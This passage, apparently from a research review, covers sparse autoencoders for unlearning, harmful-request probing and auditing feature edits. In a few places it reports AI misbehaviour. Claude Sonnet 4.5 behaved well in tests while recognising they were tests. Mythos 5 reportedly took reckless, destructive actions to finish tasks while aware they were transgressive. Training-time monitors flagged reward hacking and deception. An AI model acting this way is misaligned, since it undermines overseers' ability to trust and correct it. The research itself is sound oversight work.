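The same improvement in C therefore brings a larger reward for a part with a large E. Zehavi and colleagues measured how unequal the parts are in activations from a small Qwen model that had learned about the invented authors in TOFU. The three strongest directions in the background text had 329 times as much variance as the three strongest directions left in the forget text after the background ones were removed. Training an SAE to reconstruct activations would therefore reward describing the background far more than isolating an author.

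Their method, SCALPEL, adds a contrastive loss. For a token about some author, the positives are other tokens about the same author, including tokens from paraphrases, and the negatives come from background text. The loss is

−ln(A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻))

where A⁺ adds up exp(s/τ) over the positives and A⁻ does the same over the negatives. Here s is the cosine similarity between two tokens' feature activations, and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 0.5 and there is one positive with a similarity of 0.9 and one negative with 0.8. The loss is about 0.60. If training lowers the negative's similarity to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.18. This rewards features that are active for the author and silent elsewhere. SCALPEL also divides the dictionary into a common part and a part for the targets, and only edits features in the second.

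When tuning each method, Zehavi and colleagues scored it by the average probability of correct answers about authors outside the forget set, minus the probability of correct answers about forgotten ones:

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
| Contrastive SAE, undivided | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.518 |
| SCALPEL | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
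| Gradient difference | 0.509 | 0.517 | 0.527 |
| RMU | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |

Gradient difference fine-tunes a model to do worse on the forget set but still do well on the retain set. The contrastive SAEs did far better than the standard SAE but only matched this fine-tuning. Dividing the dictionary didn't improve these scores, although it made the top features in Qwen about six times as selective.

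SCALPEL edits activations while the model runs, and the paper describes using its features to guide weight updates as the next step. The method learns from labelled forget and retain texts and would probably need new training for each new request, so it loses part of what made SAEs attractive. In image generation, SAEmnesia (2026) likewise adds supervision to SAE training, following the earlier SAeUron.

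### What CRISP shows about features

CRISP makes the kind of large change to the intervention that Farrell and colleagues had called for, so it does not overturn their 2024 unlearning result, which tested a different edit. Its biology results do count against a broader reading of that result, that the SAEs of the time were no use for unlearning.

The features' contribution may be quite limited, however. CRISP's loss uses only feature activations, which the SAE's encoder computes. It does not use the decoder directions, along which clamping pushes the model. The SAE therefore serves as a set of detectors for virology text, and training can change the weights in any way that lowers the detectors' activations. CRISP is therefore good evidence that features are useful as training targets, but weak evidence that the model stores the concept along a feature's direction.

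Other detectors might do the same job. Difference-of-means directions, for example, were slightly better detectors in AxBench than even well-chosen SAE features, and CRISP already requires the two sets of text needed to compute such a direction.

The comparison with RMU can't settle this, because the two methods differ in much more than the SAE. CRISP applies its losses at many layers, trains LoRA weights and has a coherence loss, while RMU applies its loss at one layer and trains some of the original weights. To isolate the SAE's share, researchers would have to keep CRISP's layers, LoRA weights, texts and amount of tuning the same and change only what the unlearning loss acts on:

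| What the unlearning loss acts on | What it would mean if this did as well as CRISP |
|---|---|
| A difference-of-means direction at each layer, computed from the same two corpora | Labelled text is enough, and the SAE adds at most readable names |
| Random features that are equally active on the target text | Choosing features for their link to the target adds little |
| The whole activation, pushed towards a random vector as in RMU | CRISP's lead comes from its other training choices |

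The difference-of-means version matters most because it takes the least compute of the serious alternatives. One run should also omit the λc term, because that term suppresses unselected features too.

Suslik and colleagues provide indirect evidence that useful features need not come from an SAE. Their method, EMBER, edits token embeddings, the vectors into which a model first converts its input. It finds features with sparse matrix factorisation, which breaks a table of embeddings into a small set of shared directions, and subtracts those related to the target concept. When they added EMBER to both methods in Gemma, accuracy on the target fell to 29.2% for CRISP and 29.9% for RMU, while accuracy on similar topics rose to 82.0% and 80.8%. RMU's accuracy on the target had been more than 10 points higher than CRISP's, so features found without an SAE closed nearly all of that gap.

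## The case for using sparse autoencoders less for control

Other tools could probably do much of what SAEs do in these editing methods, and some researchers have concluded that SAEs deserve a smaller role. The best-known are Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who announced in March 2025 that they were making SAE research a lower priority. They had good reason to want SAEs to succeed, since they had made the Gemma Scope SAEs and one of them, Arthur Conmy, had worked on the original biology study.

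Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check a dictionary against, so the team proposed a practical test. If SAEs will one day help with hard problems, such as finding out whether a model is deceiving its developers, they should already make something possible that is difficult without them. The team would have been encouraged even if an SAE had only come close to a good baseline, as long as it worked in a clearly different way.

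### Harmful requests in disguise

The team chose the task of detecting, from a model's activations, that a user wants help with something harmful. They worked with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, mostly at layer 20. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, which are pieces of text meant to get a model to comply, to some harmful requests. They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. They then tested the probes on data that differed from the training data in several ways:

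| | Training data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| Harmless requests | Alpaca | Requests that only seem toxic, and an internal chat data set |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and an adversarial suffix | Two other jailbreak prompts |
| Harmless tasks on harmful text | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat in capitals; find synonyms |

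The data included 4,046 training examples and 3,850 unfamiliar ones, on which Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe can use every dimension of the activation, so it may rely on patterns that go with harmful requests only in the training data. A probe limited to a few features with clear meanings should have less opportunity to do this.

Instead, the linear probe generalized better, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. (AUROC, the same measure as AxBench's detection score, is the probability that a harmful prompt gets a higher reading than a harmless one.) No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features fit it and worked on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar data.

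The SAEs' training data might have explained their poor results. The Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models were trained on the chat model's activations on ordinary web text, which included none of the model's own replies in conversations. The team therefore trained new SAEs on chat data and also tuned the old ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally, but the tuned SAEs closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

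Part of the remaining gap comes from what the SAE fails to reconstruct. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation, its AUROC fell by less than 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. A drop from 0.999 to about 0.95 means the probe ranks one pair of prompts in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. With a tuned SAE, the loss on unfamiliar data was still 0.039. This probe could use the whole reconstruction, so choosing better features would not have recovered the lost information.

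SAEs did help in preparing the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have done well just by detecting question marks. The team removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. They acknowledge that this slightly favours the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same false cues.

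### What the result implies about the features

Smith and colleagues are less sure why the features did badly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many features to express it. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts poorly or missed some of them. It may also represent false cues just as cleanly as real ones, so limiting the number of features would not favour the real ones. The team guess that several of these explanations are true.

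Whether to wait for better SAEs depends partly on why current ones fail. Better training could fix concepts that are missing or badly learned, but it would not help people detect things that the model doesn't treat as single concepts. "Dangerous biology" could well be such a category, since whether a piece of virology is dangerous depends partly on what people might do with it.

The team also admit that they became more confused about their original prediction and no longer assumed that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

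### 113 data sets

A single task might suit SAEs badly, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The study used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main results on Llama-3.1-8B. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind interpretability team, were among its authors, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

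Their comparison imitates the choice that someone building a classifier would face:

1. Train five conventional kinds of classifier on the model's activations, including logistic regression (the usual linear probe) and a small neural network.
2. Pick the one that does best on validation data, and record its score on separate test data.
3. Add classifiers that use 16 or 128 SAE features to the set of candidates, and pick again.
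4. Compare the two test scores.

If SAEs are useful, adding SAE classifiers to the options should raise the average test score. With plenty of balanced data, SAE classifiers were chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. This can happen because the classifier that does best on the validation data isn't always the best on the test data.

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, since an SAE loses some information and a conventional classifier with enough data works well without one. They were more hopeful about difficult conditions, so they reduced the training data to as few as two examples, limited one answer to as little as 5% of the data, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. For eight tasks, they also changed the test prompts, for instance by using another language or replacing historical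 figures with cartoon characters. The SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression on these prompts.

All the main tests used layer 20 because the conventional classifiers did best there. This may have favoured those classifiers a little, since some concepts might have had a clear feature at another layer. But the choice of layer seems unlikely to explain a result that held across so many tasks and conditions.

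Several early successes disappeared when the researchers improved the baselines. One involved information spread across a whole text. The first baseline classifiers read only the last token, and an SAE classifier beat them on 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE classifier could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, it won on 19.6%. Its share of wins fell to 8.7% when the researchers added a baseline classifier that could also read every token.

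With some work, researchers also used ordinary logistic regression to find the same faults in data that SAEs had revealed. One SAE feature had picked out sentences that a grammar data set wrongly labelled as correct, and others had shown that AI-written texts in another data set ended with a full stop more often than human ones. The researchers still thought SAEs made the search considerably easier in practice, partly because public tools already let people browse the features.

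### What DeepMind concluded and did next

The DeepMind team say the probing results alone would not have made them change direction. They also cite the failed unlearning test, AxBench, the study of 113 tasks, and dictionary flaws such as absorption. Their main worry is how few clear successes there were. They argue that if SAEs were a large advance, it should be easier to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

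They lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs "for the moment" and suspected that the field had invested too much in them, but they did not call SAEs useless or ask others to stop. They planned to keep using SAEs to explore unexplained behaviour and debug data, and said they might return to basic research if someone made significant progress on the main flaws. They cited Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging sign and recommended that future work focus more on understanding and fixing such flaws and less on improving reconstruction.

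Nine months later, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) set out the team's general strategy. It recommends choosing a measurable task that tracks progress towards a real safety goal, and trying the simplest methods first. The team thinks it made serious tactical errors in 2024 by judging SAEs on how well they reconstructed activations with few features. Those scores improved, but the team couldn't tell what better scores would allow anyone to do.

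Google DeepMind's main example is an edit that Anthropic made to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's alignment tests, the model appeared to misbehave 0% of the time, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind, the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. This example is more relevant to control than the probing experiments because it compares edits to a large commercial model. However, it is only one case, and the vector might have caused misbehaviour directly if it contained concepts related to misbehaviour, although the DeepMind team doubt that this happened.

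Nanda (2025) argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but perform worse than steering vectors and linear probes when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Both failed tests involved concepts known in advance.

Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that by July 2026 the team had moved most of its effort to other topics. The team helped build probes that detect misuse of Gemini, Google's commercial model. It also investigates suspicious behaviour to find out whether a model had bad intentions, and builds agents that report how a change in training has altered a model. Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates* lists five posts from the summer of 2026, and none has SAEs in its title. The team did release Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and related tools for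 the Gemma 3 models, but mainly to support research by others.

### A cue that nobody can isolate

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, made the most detailed objections in an online discussion of the March 2025 update. He doubts that the probing experiment tested SAEs rather than a general idea about classifiers. Even if an SAE divided a model's activations perfectly into human concepts, he argues, a classifier limited to a few of those concepts might not work better on unfamiliar data. If so, the experiment's failure is weak evidence about the quality of the features. Nanda replied that the size of the performance gap still counts against SAEs. He would have accepted slightly worse performance, but a large gap suggests that the SAE didn't find the right concepts, or that harmful intent isn't one.

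Marks thinks a fairer test would let people read the features' labels and choose which features to keep or remove. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three of the tasks with changed prompts. They had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. For the task of recognising the phrase "living room", the model ranked a feature for mentions of living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. On two of the tasks, using only the top feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 compared with using all eight. So labels can help a classifier, although these are modest gains on a few tasks.

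Marks argues more broadly that SAEs may solve a problem for which there are very few other methods. In the SAEBench test for spurious correlations, for example, every professor in the training biographies is male and every nurse is female, so the classifier learns a mix of profession and gender. A difference of means between professors and nurses would also mix the two. But someone can look through the SAE features that the classifier uses, recognise the ones for gender and ablate them, without needing any biographies of female professors or male nurses.

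He expects the same problem to arise with more serious consequences. A model that says what it believes and one that says what people want to hear may give identical answers on all the data their developers can check. If the two mechanisms involve different features, the developers might still be able to remove the unwanted one.

Simply deleting words such as "she" and "his" from the biographies also works well, and Marks accepts that this makes him less confident that the method would succeed on harder cases. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would come up much in practice, because developers could collect better data with the effort they would otherwise spend on interpretability.

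The DeepMind team take the problem seriously. They supervised the work on concept ablation fine-tuning, which they describe as a way to control fine-tuning when developers can't remove a false cue from the training data. So the two sides disagree mainly about how often the problem will arise and how much SAEs will help solve it.

Marks's argument does little for the two failed tests, however, because researchers have labelled examples for both.

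### From detecting to editing

Another objection is that probing experiments measure detection, while control requires editing. In the same discussion, a researcher recalled experiments from 2023 in which linear probes classified well but their directions didn't work for steering or ablation, while the difference between class averages worked for both. AxBench later found similar results. So the fact that a linear probe detected harmful requests better than SAE features did doesn't imply that the probe's direction would make a better edit.

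The objection is correct, but SAE features have usually done worse than supervised methods in separate tests of editing too. Methods such as dynamic guardrails and ARIA also depend heavily on detection, because they use features to decide when to act. If a linear probe recognises the dangerous subject more reliably, especially in unfamiliar prompts, it may be the better trigger.

Detection tests may also be the wrong way to judge an SAE. One commenter suggested that a model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the one in the benchmarks. A feature that captured the model's concept would score lower on the benchmark but could better predict what the model will do. The commenter proposed testing whether features predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. This test would be more relevant to control, since an edit has to act on the concepts the model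 uses.

### Should practical tests guide research?

Some researchers accept the negative results but don't think practical tests should decide what the field works on. One reply to DeepMind's strategy argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be used, and imagined Newton or Darwin having to explain the benefits of their theories before inventing them. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) adds that interpretability methods have drawbacks that other methods don't, so comparing the two favors whatever raises the score, even if it produces no understanding.

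Leo Gao gives a fuller defence in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares studying a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas full access to its workings may reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that understanding why a safety method works helps people predict when it will stop working, which is important because future models may be very different.

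Gao agrees that research needs feedback, but he would measure understanding directly. One test he proposes replaces a model's real activations with ones predicted from the written explanations of its features, and checks whether the model still performs as well. He notes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind. This result, reported by a defender of the field, is discouraging for anyone who wants to edit a model by reading feature labels, because it means the labels leave out much of what the features do.

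The progress that Gao cites also has little to do with SAEs. He and his colleagues train new models in which most connections are absent, and can explain a simple behaviour in them with about half a dozen components. An earlier explanation of a similarly complex behaviour in an ordinary model involved more than two dozen attention heads. His argument is a good reason to continue long-term research, but not to choose today's SAEs over a supervised direction for editing a model.

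The DeepMind team concede much of this, agreeing that undirected research has sometimes been highly fruitful and that part of the field should do it. But they think the next researcher to choose a project will probably achieve more by working on a practical problem, since many researchers already prefer basic science. This argument depends on the field's current balance between practical and basic work, which the team admit they find hard to assess.

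### What developers use features for in 2026

Anthropic has kept SAEs in regular use, though mostly for investigation. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model in February 2026, lists SAE features among its "practical tools for investigating model behavior". The researchers also repeated the kind of experiment they had done on Sonnet 4.5, inhibiting the model's representations of being evaluated. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes their finding that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, in particular cooperation with harmful instructions. The researchers edited the model's activations to make a test more realistic. The same edit would be a poor safeguard because it makes the model behave worse.

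With Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic added large-scale monitoring of internal activations during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for its results. *Section 4b* of hugobowne's online summary of the card describes an automatic system that flags samples of the model's work using SAE features for concepts such as reward hacking and deception. According to another part, *White-Box Interpretability*, the researchers used gradients to find features with an important effect on behaviour, much as Farrell and colleagues had done for biology questions. These included "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

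Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a task, and that its internal activity indicates awareness that these actions are transgressive. This finding would be hard to get from the model's answers alone. In the same month, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described SAEs as a valuable tool and presented a new variant, so the company is still developing them.

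In all of these examples, Anthropic uses features to study or monitor a model, which is the role the DeepMind team recommended for them. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic planned to use other methods to make the public model less helpful with building advanced AI. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), a DeepLearning.AI article, quotes the system card as listing "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". A steering vector can come from an SAE, but the quoted list doesn't mention SAE features.

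Anthropic applied these restrictions without telling users, but dropped that policy within 48 hours after strong criticism. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, classifiers in the revised system screen for requests about biological capabilities, cyber capabilities and building frontier AI models. If one is triggered, the user is told, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5.

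## Whether an edit can be audited from its feature labels

Even if feature edits work no better than fine-tuning, people might prefer them because the features have labels. Farrell and colleagues tried SAEs partly for this reason. A safety team or a regulator could read the labels of the edited features and judge whether the edit was the right one.

To rely on such a list, an auditor would need three things:

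1. The labels predict what changes in the model's behaviour.
2. The named features cause the change, so an equally large edit to other features would not have the same effect.
3. The record includes everything else that changed.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) set a similar standard in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They consider a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected passages that activate the feature. For stronger support, the label must also remain accurate on passages that almost fit it and distinguish the feature from similar ones. For a claim of control, they ask for matched baselines and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence.

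### Flowers and financial crises

Ashuach and colleagues published labels for some of the features that CRISP targeted in its biology test. The labels come from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. In layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, all ten published labels concern infections, microbes or the immune system. But in layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B, the label for feature 4008 concerns flowers and their seasonal behaviour, and the label for feature 11127 concerns financial crises.

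When Ashuach and colleagues looked more closely, they found that feature 4008 is also active on text about viral replication, and feature 11127 on text about poisonings, terrorist attacks and missile alerts. They suggest that the SAE may have mixed several concepts in one feature, or that Neuronpedia's labels may describe only part of what a feature responds to. Three more of the ten labels for Gemma, which refer to economic inequality, ongoing commitments and technical codes, also have no obvious link to biology. An auditor would therefore question half the labels, even though the edit scored well.

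We can't tell from the label alone whether feature 4008 really combines flowers and viruses or the label is just incomplete. If the feature does combine them, suppressing it could damage harmless knowledge of plants. If the label is just incomplete, the feature may be a good choice to suppress.

Labels can still help an auditor decide what to test. Another feature on the Gemma list is labelled as vaccines and immunisation, so an auditor should check whether the edited model still gives sound advice about vaccines.

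Some labels fail a simple test, in which a language model writes new text to fit the label and researchers check whether the feature responds. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia. Feature 1943 had a label about web development instructions, but text written to fit it produced no activation, because the feature responds to the programming language Dart. Feature 31936 was labelled as being about third-person singular verbs, but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. These examples illustrate the advantages of a new labelling method, so they don't show how common such errors are.

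### Features that miss their own concept

Labels also don't reveal when a feature is inactive on part of its own concept, as with absorption. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens:

1. Collect 15 passages that activate a feature.
2. Show them to a language model, without any label, and have it write ten similar passages.
3. Record the share of new passages that activate the feature. This is the feature's sensitivity.

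They applied this to a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million features. Of 1,347 features with very good interpretability scores, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Differences between the new passages and the originals do not explain these failures. People who judged 62 of the passages that had failed to activate a feature found 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for passages that did activate it.

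Only about 6% of these features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or below, so most well-labelled features seem fairly reliable. But the test excluded 79% of the sample because those features were rare or did not respond to shortened versions of their own passages. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour simpler features. A feature for an obscure laboratory technique could easily be among those excluded.

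*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a feature's decoder direction matches a known concept but the encoder never activates the feature when the concept is present.

### Interpretability and steering

Automated interpretability scores can be used to test labels on a larger scale, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a feature is well trained. Korznikov and colleagues found that roughly 30% of features scored above 0.7 even when the encoder was random and frozen.

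These scores also cover only the text that activates a feature, while an auditor wants to know what changing the feature does. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They computed each SAE's average interpretability score and average AxBench steering score to examine whether the two were correlated.

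To compare the two rankings, they used Kendall's τ. For every pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one either steers better or steers worse. Without ties, τ is

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Across 4,005 pairs of SAEs, the correlation τ between interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the scores were unrelated. The correlation varied a lot between groups, from 0.42 among JumpReLU SAEs to −0.20 among Gated ones, and from 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs to around zero or below among the least sparse. The smaller groups have wide intervals, so these differences are uncertain.

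Wang and colleagues then kept only features that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. This more than doubled the average steering score in all three models, but τ fell to 0.08, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22. So among the features most useful for steering, interpretability scores barely predicted which SAEs steered well.

The result applies to whole dictionaries and doesn't rule out that, within one dictionary, features with better labels have more predictable effects. The researchers also kept only the best-scoring group of features for each SAE, which may have added noise and weakened the correlation. They still expect feature descriptions to be useful for tasks such as filtering data.

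One remedy is to label features by both the text that activates them and their effect on the output, as *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) argues. Arad and colleagues found that the two often differ.

A feature's effect can change with the strength of the edit. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, whose label referred to disclaimers about being an AI. The model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Amplifying the feature at high strength eliminated the disclaimers, although its label would suggest an increase. At half that strength, some answers took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority were fully coherent. An audit record therefore has to state the strength of the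 edit and give a predicted effect that applies at that strength.

### Suppressing the right directions and random ones

Even if the labels are accurate and the model loses the target knowledge, the named features may not be responsible for the loss. In the decoder-swap control, for example, random directions worked as well as biology directions in one of two models.

Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an edit to a model's weights can be audited from its feature labels. They used LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. It starts with a masked answer and fills in the tokens over several steps, whereas most language models write from left to right.

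The target was knowledge of cybersecurity, as measured by WMDP. At each of three layers, Seo and Kim selected the 64 features whose average squared activation was highest on cybersecurity text relative to Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA to shrink the part of its activations that lies along those features' decoder directions:

loss = λ ‖P h‖² + terms that preserve other behaviour

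Here h is the activation, P projects it onto the space spanned by the 64 directions, and λ sets the strength. The other terms train the model to predict masked words in Wikipedia text and to keep its original answer probabilities on a set of MMLU questions.

They compared this edit with three controls:

- **Random SAE directions.** These are 64 decoder directions drawn at random from the same dictionary. If they work as well, choosing features for their link to cybersecurity adds nothing.
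- **Gaussian directions.** These are 64 random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional activation space. They show how much damage comes from suppressing any space of this size, without an SAE.
- **No suppression.** This run keeps the preserving terms and drops the first term of the loss, to check whether the extra training alone changes the scores.

At a strength of 0.2, the results were:

| Directions suppressed | Cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
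|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0 | 64.6 |
| None, training only | 43.1 | 64.5 |
| Gaussian | 32.4 | 62.2 |
| Random SAE | 30.2 | 61.7 |
| Selected SAE | 26.8 | 60.3 |

The training alone had almost no effect, so the suppression caused the drops. Suppressing the selected features lowered the cybersecurity score most, but suppressing random features from the same dictionary lowered it about four-fifths as much, and suppressing Gaussian directions about two-thirds as much. Suppressing the selected features also reduced general knowledge the most. Cybersecurity accuracy fell by 3.8 points for every MMLU point lost with the selected features, compared with about 4.4 points for both random controls.

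The conclusion was the same at other strengths. At 0.025, the selected and Gaussian directions gave nearly the same cybersecurity score, but MMLU was lower with the selected ones. At 0.4, cybersecurity scores were close to chance with both, and MMLU fell to 54.1% with the selected directions and 58.2% with the Gaussian ones. In the comparison most favourable to the selected directions, they scored 1.2 points lower on cybersecurity at 0.05 than the Gaussian directions did at 0.1, with the same MMLU score. The interval for this difference includes zero, and Seo and Kim picked this pair after seeing the results.

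Even the drop in cybersecurity accuracy is hard to interpret as lost knowledge, because the edited models had largely stopped answering. When Seo and Kim had the models at strength 0.2 write answers to 100 cybersecurity questions, 91% of answers were empty with the selected directions and 90% with the Gaussian ones. The multiple-choice test does not detect this because it compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. In the model edited with selected features, the median combined probability of those letters had fallen from 98% to 0.2%. The test counted this model as correct on 24 of the 100 questions for which it wrote nothing.

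The selected features did better in some later tests. With three training runs at a strength of 0.025, they lowered the cybersecurity score by 1.9 points, while random SAE features lowered it by 0.5 at the same MMLU score. Gaussian directions also lowered it by 1.9 points, and by 2.5 when Seo and Kim adjusted their strength to account for activations being larger along the selected directions, which makes the same strength have a larger effect there. With a newly trained SAE, the selected features lowered the score by 2.4 points more than adjusted Gaussian directions at similar MMLU scores, but the model gave fewer valid answers. That comparison used a single training run.

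Seo and Kim also tested whether the edit should change as the model fills in its answer. The features most associated with cybersecurity differed considerably between early and late steps. But matching the suppressed features to the current step had no clear advantage over deliberately mismatching them.

### Why the features can miss their target

The method selects a feature by its activation but suppresses its decoder direction, so the edit can have more effect on text where the feature is inactive. Suppose the model's activations measure +3 along a feature's direction on cybersecurity text and −5 on Wikipedia text. Because the encoder outputs nothing below zero, the feature's activation is 3 on cybersecurity text and 0 on Wikipedia text, and it looks like a good target. But the squared lengths along the direction are 9 and 25, so suppressing it affects Wikipedia text more.

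Seo and Kim found this pattern in the real model. On new texts, the features they had selected for the early and middle steps were more active on cybersecurity than on Wikipedia, but the space spanned by those features contained more of the activation's squared length on Wikipedia. So a label that correctly describes when a feature is active can still mislead us about what an edit along that feature's direction will disturb.

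This explanation applies to edits that shrink a direction in both its positive and negative senses. Ablating a feature, by contrast, changes only text where the feature is active, and CRISP penalises the activation itself. The study also covers only one diffusion model and one subject, so CRISP might do better against the same controls. But until someone runs those controls on CRISP, its feature list doesn't show that the listed features caused the forgetting.

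Random controls give a somewhat better result for features in ordinary language models. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) searched two Gemma 3 models for features that predict wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. They excluded features that mainly tracked the answer letter, the prompt wording or similar artefacts, then edited 55 of the remaining features one at a time.

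Editing the selected features in the question or the answer options shifted the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random active features. It also corrected 0.19% of wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for random features. But at the last token of the prompt, random features had the larger effect. The direction of the selected features' effects also wasn't stable when Nourbakhsh and colleagues reworded the prompt or reordered the options, so an auditor who verified an effect on one version of a question could not count on it for another.

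### Finding everything else that changed

A list of each feature's side effects would not be enough to audit an edit, because effects can combine. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features in Qwen3-1.7B whose labels referred to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three together at the same strength replaced the content of those answers with placeholder text, although nothing in the labels suggests that these features help a model write a recipe.

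The damage depended on which directions the edit used. The three features together produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. Common automatic checks can miss similar damage. Some edited models used only a third of their normal variety of words but still passed checks for repetition and unusual length.

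Some side effects may be predictable. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered with 300 features in each of four models and recorded how many features in a later layer changed. Simple statistics, such as how close a feature's decoder direction is to those of its neighbours, predicted this number better than how often the feature was active did. In Llama-3.1-8B, features predicted to have few side effects changed about a quarter fewer other features, relative to the size of their effect, than those predicted to have many.

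The most useful statistic differed between models, so an auditor would have to fit a new predictor for each one. Duan also counted changes only among features that are often active, so changes to knowledge that the SAE represents with rare features, or leaves in its reconstruction error, could go uncounted. *Look Before You Steer* proposes that crowded decoder directions may cause more side effects but leaves testing this to future work.

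### A worked audit record

A useful record would state the prediction before the test. The example below uses Gemma's flower feature, but the scores are invented. Each set contains 500 questions.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Feature | 4008, layer 14, set to zero wherever it is active, with the reconstruction error kept |
| Label | Flowers and their seasonal behaviour |
| Predicted effect | Flower questions fall from 80% to about 60%. Virus questions stay at 70% and general questions at 60%. |
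| Measured effect | Flowers 78%, viruses 61%, general 60% |
| Same-sized edit to a random, equally active feature | Flowers 79%, viruses 69%, general 60% |

The prediction from the label was wrong for both flowers and viruses. The edit lowered the virus score by eight points more than the random edit did, which is unlikely to be chance, so the feature affects the model's answers about viruses. A developer who wants to remove virology might reasonably keep the edit, but the record would need a new label, and the auditor would have to test that label on new questions.

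The flower result is harder to interpret. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a model can use a feature without needing it if the same information is available by another route. The feature may therefore contribute to knowledge of flowers even though ablating it hardly changed the score.

The unchanged general score could also hide worse performance in one small subject or an increase in empty answers. For an edit to 30 features, the auditor would also need a record for all 30 together.

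### How the five responses compare

Dictionaries with less absorption could make labels more reliable, because fewer features would fail to activate when their concept is present. But Tian and colleagues found that average feature sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, in all seven designs they compared.

Choosing features by their effects gives an auditor better evidence that they cause the behavior, because selecting them already involves intervening on them. The labels may help less, since the interpretability scores in the study by Wang and colleagues predicted little about steering with the most effective features. Methods that edit only when a subject comes up are easier to inspect in one respect, because an auditor can test the trigger separately from the edit.

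A supervised direction comes with the example texts used to find it instead of an automatically written label, but auditing it still requires random controls and a broad search for side effects.

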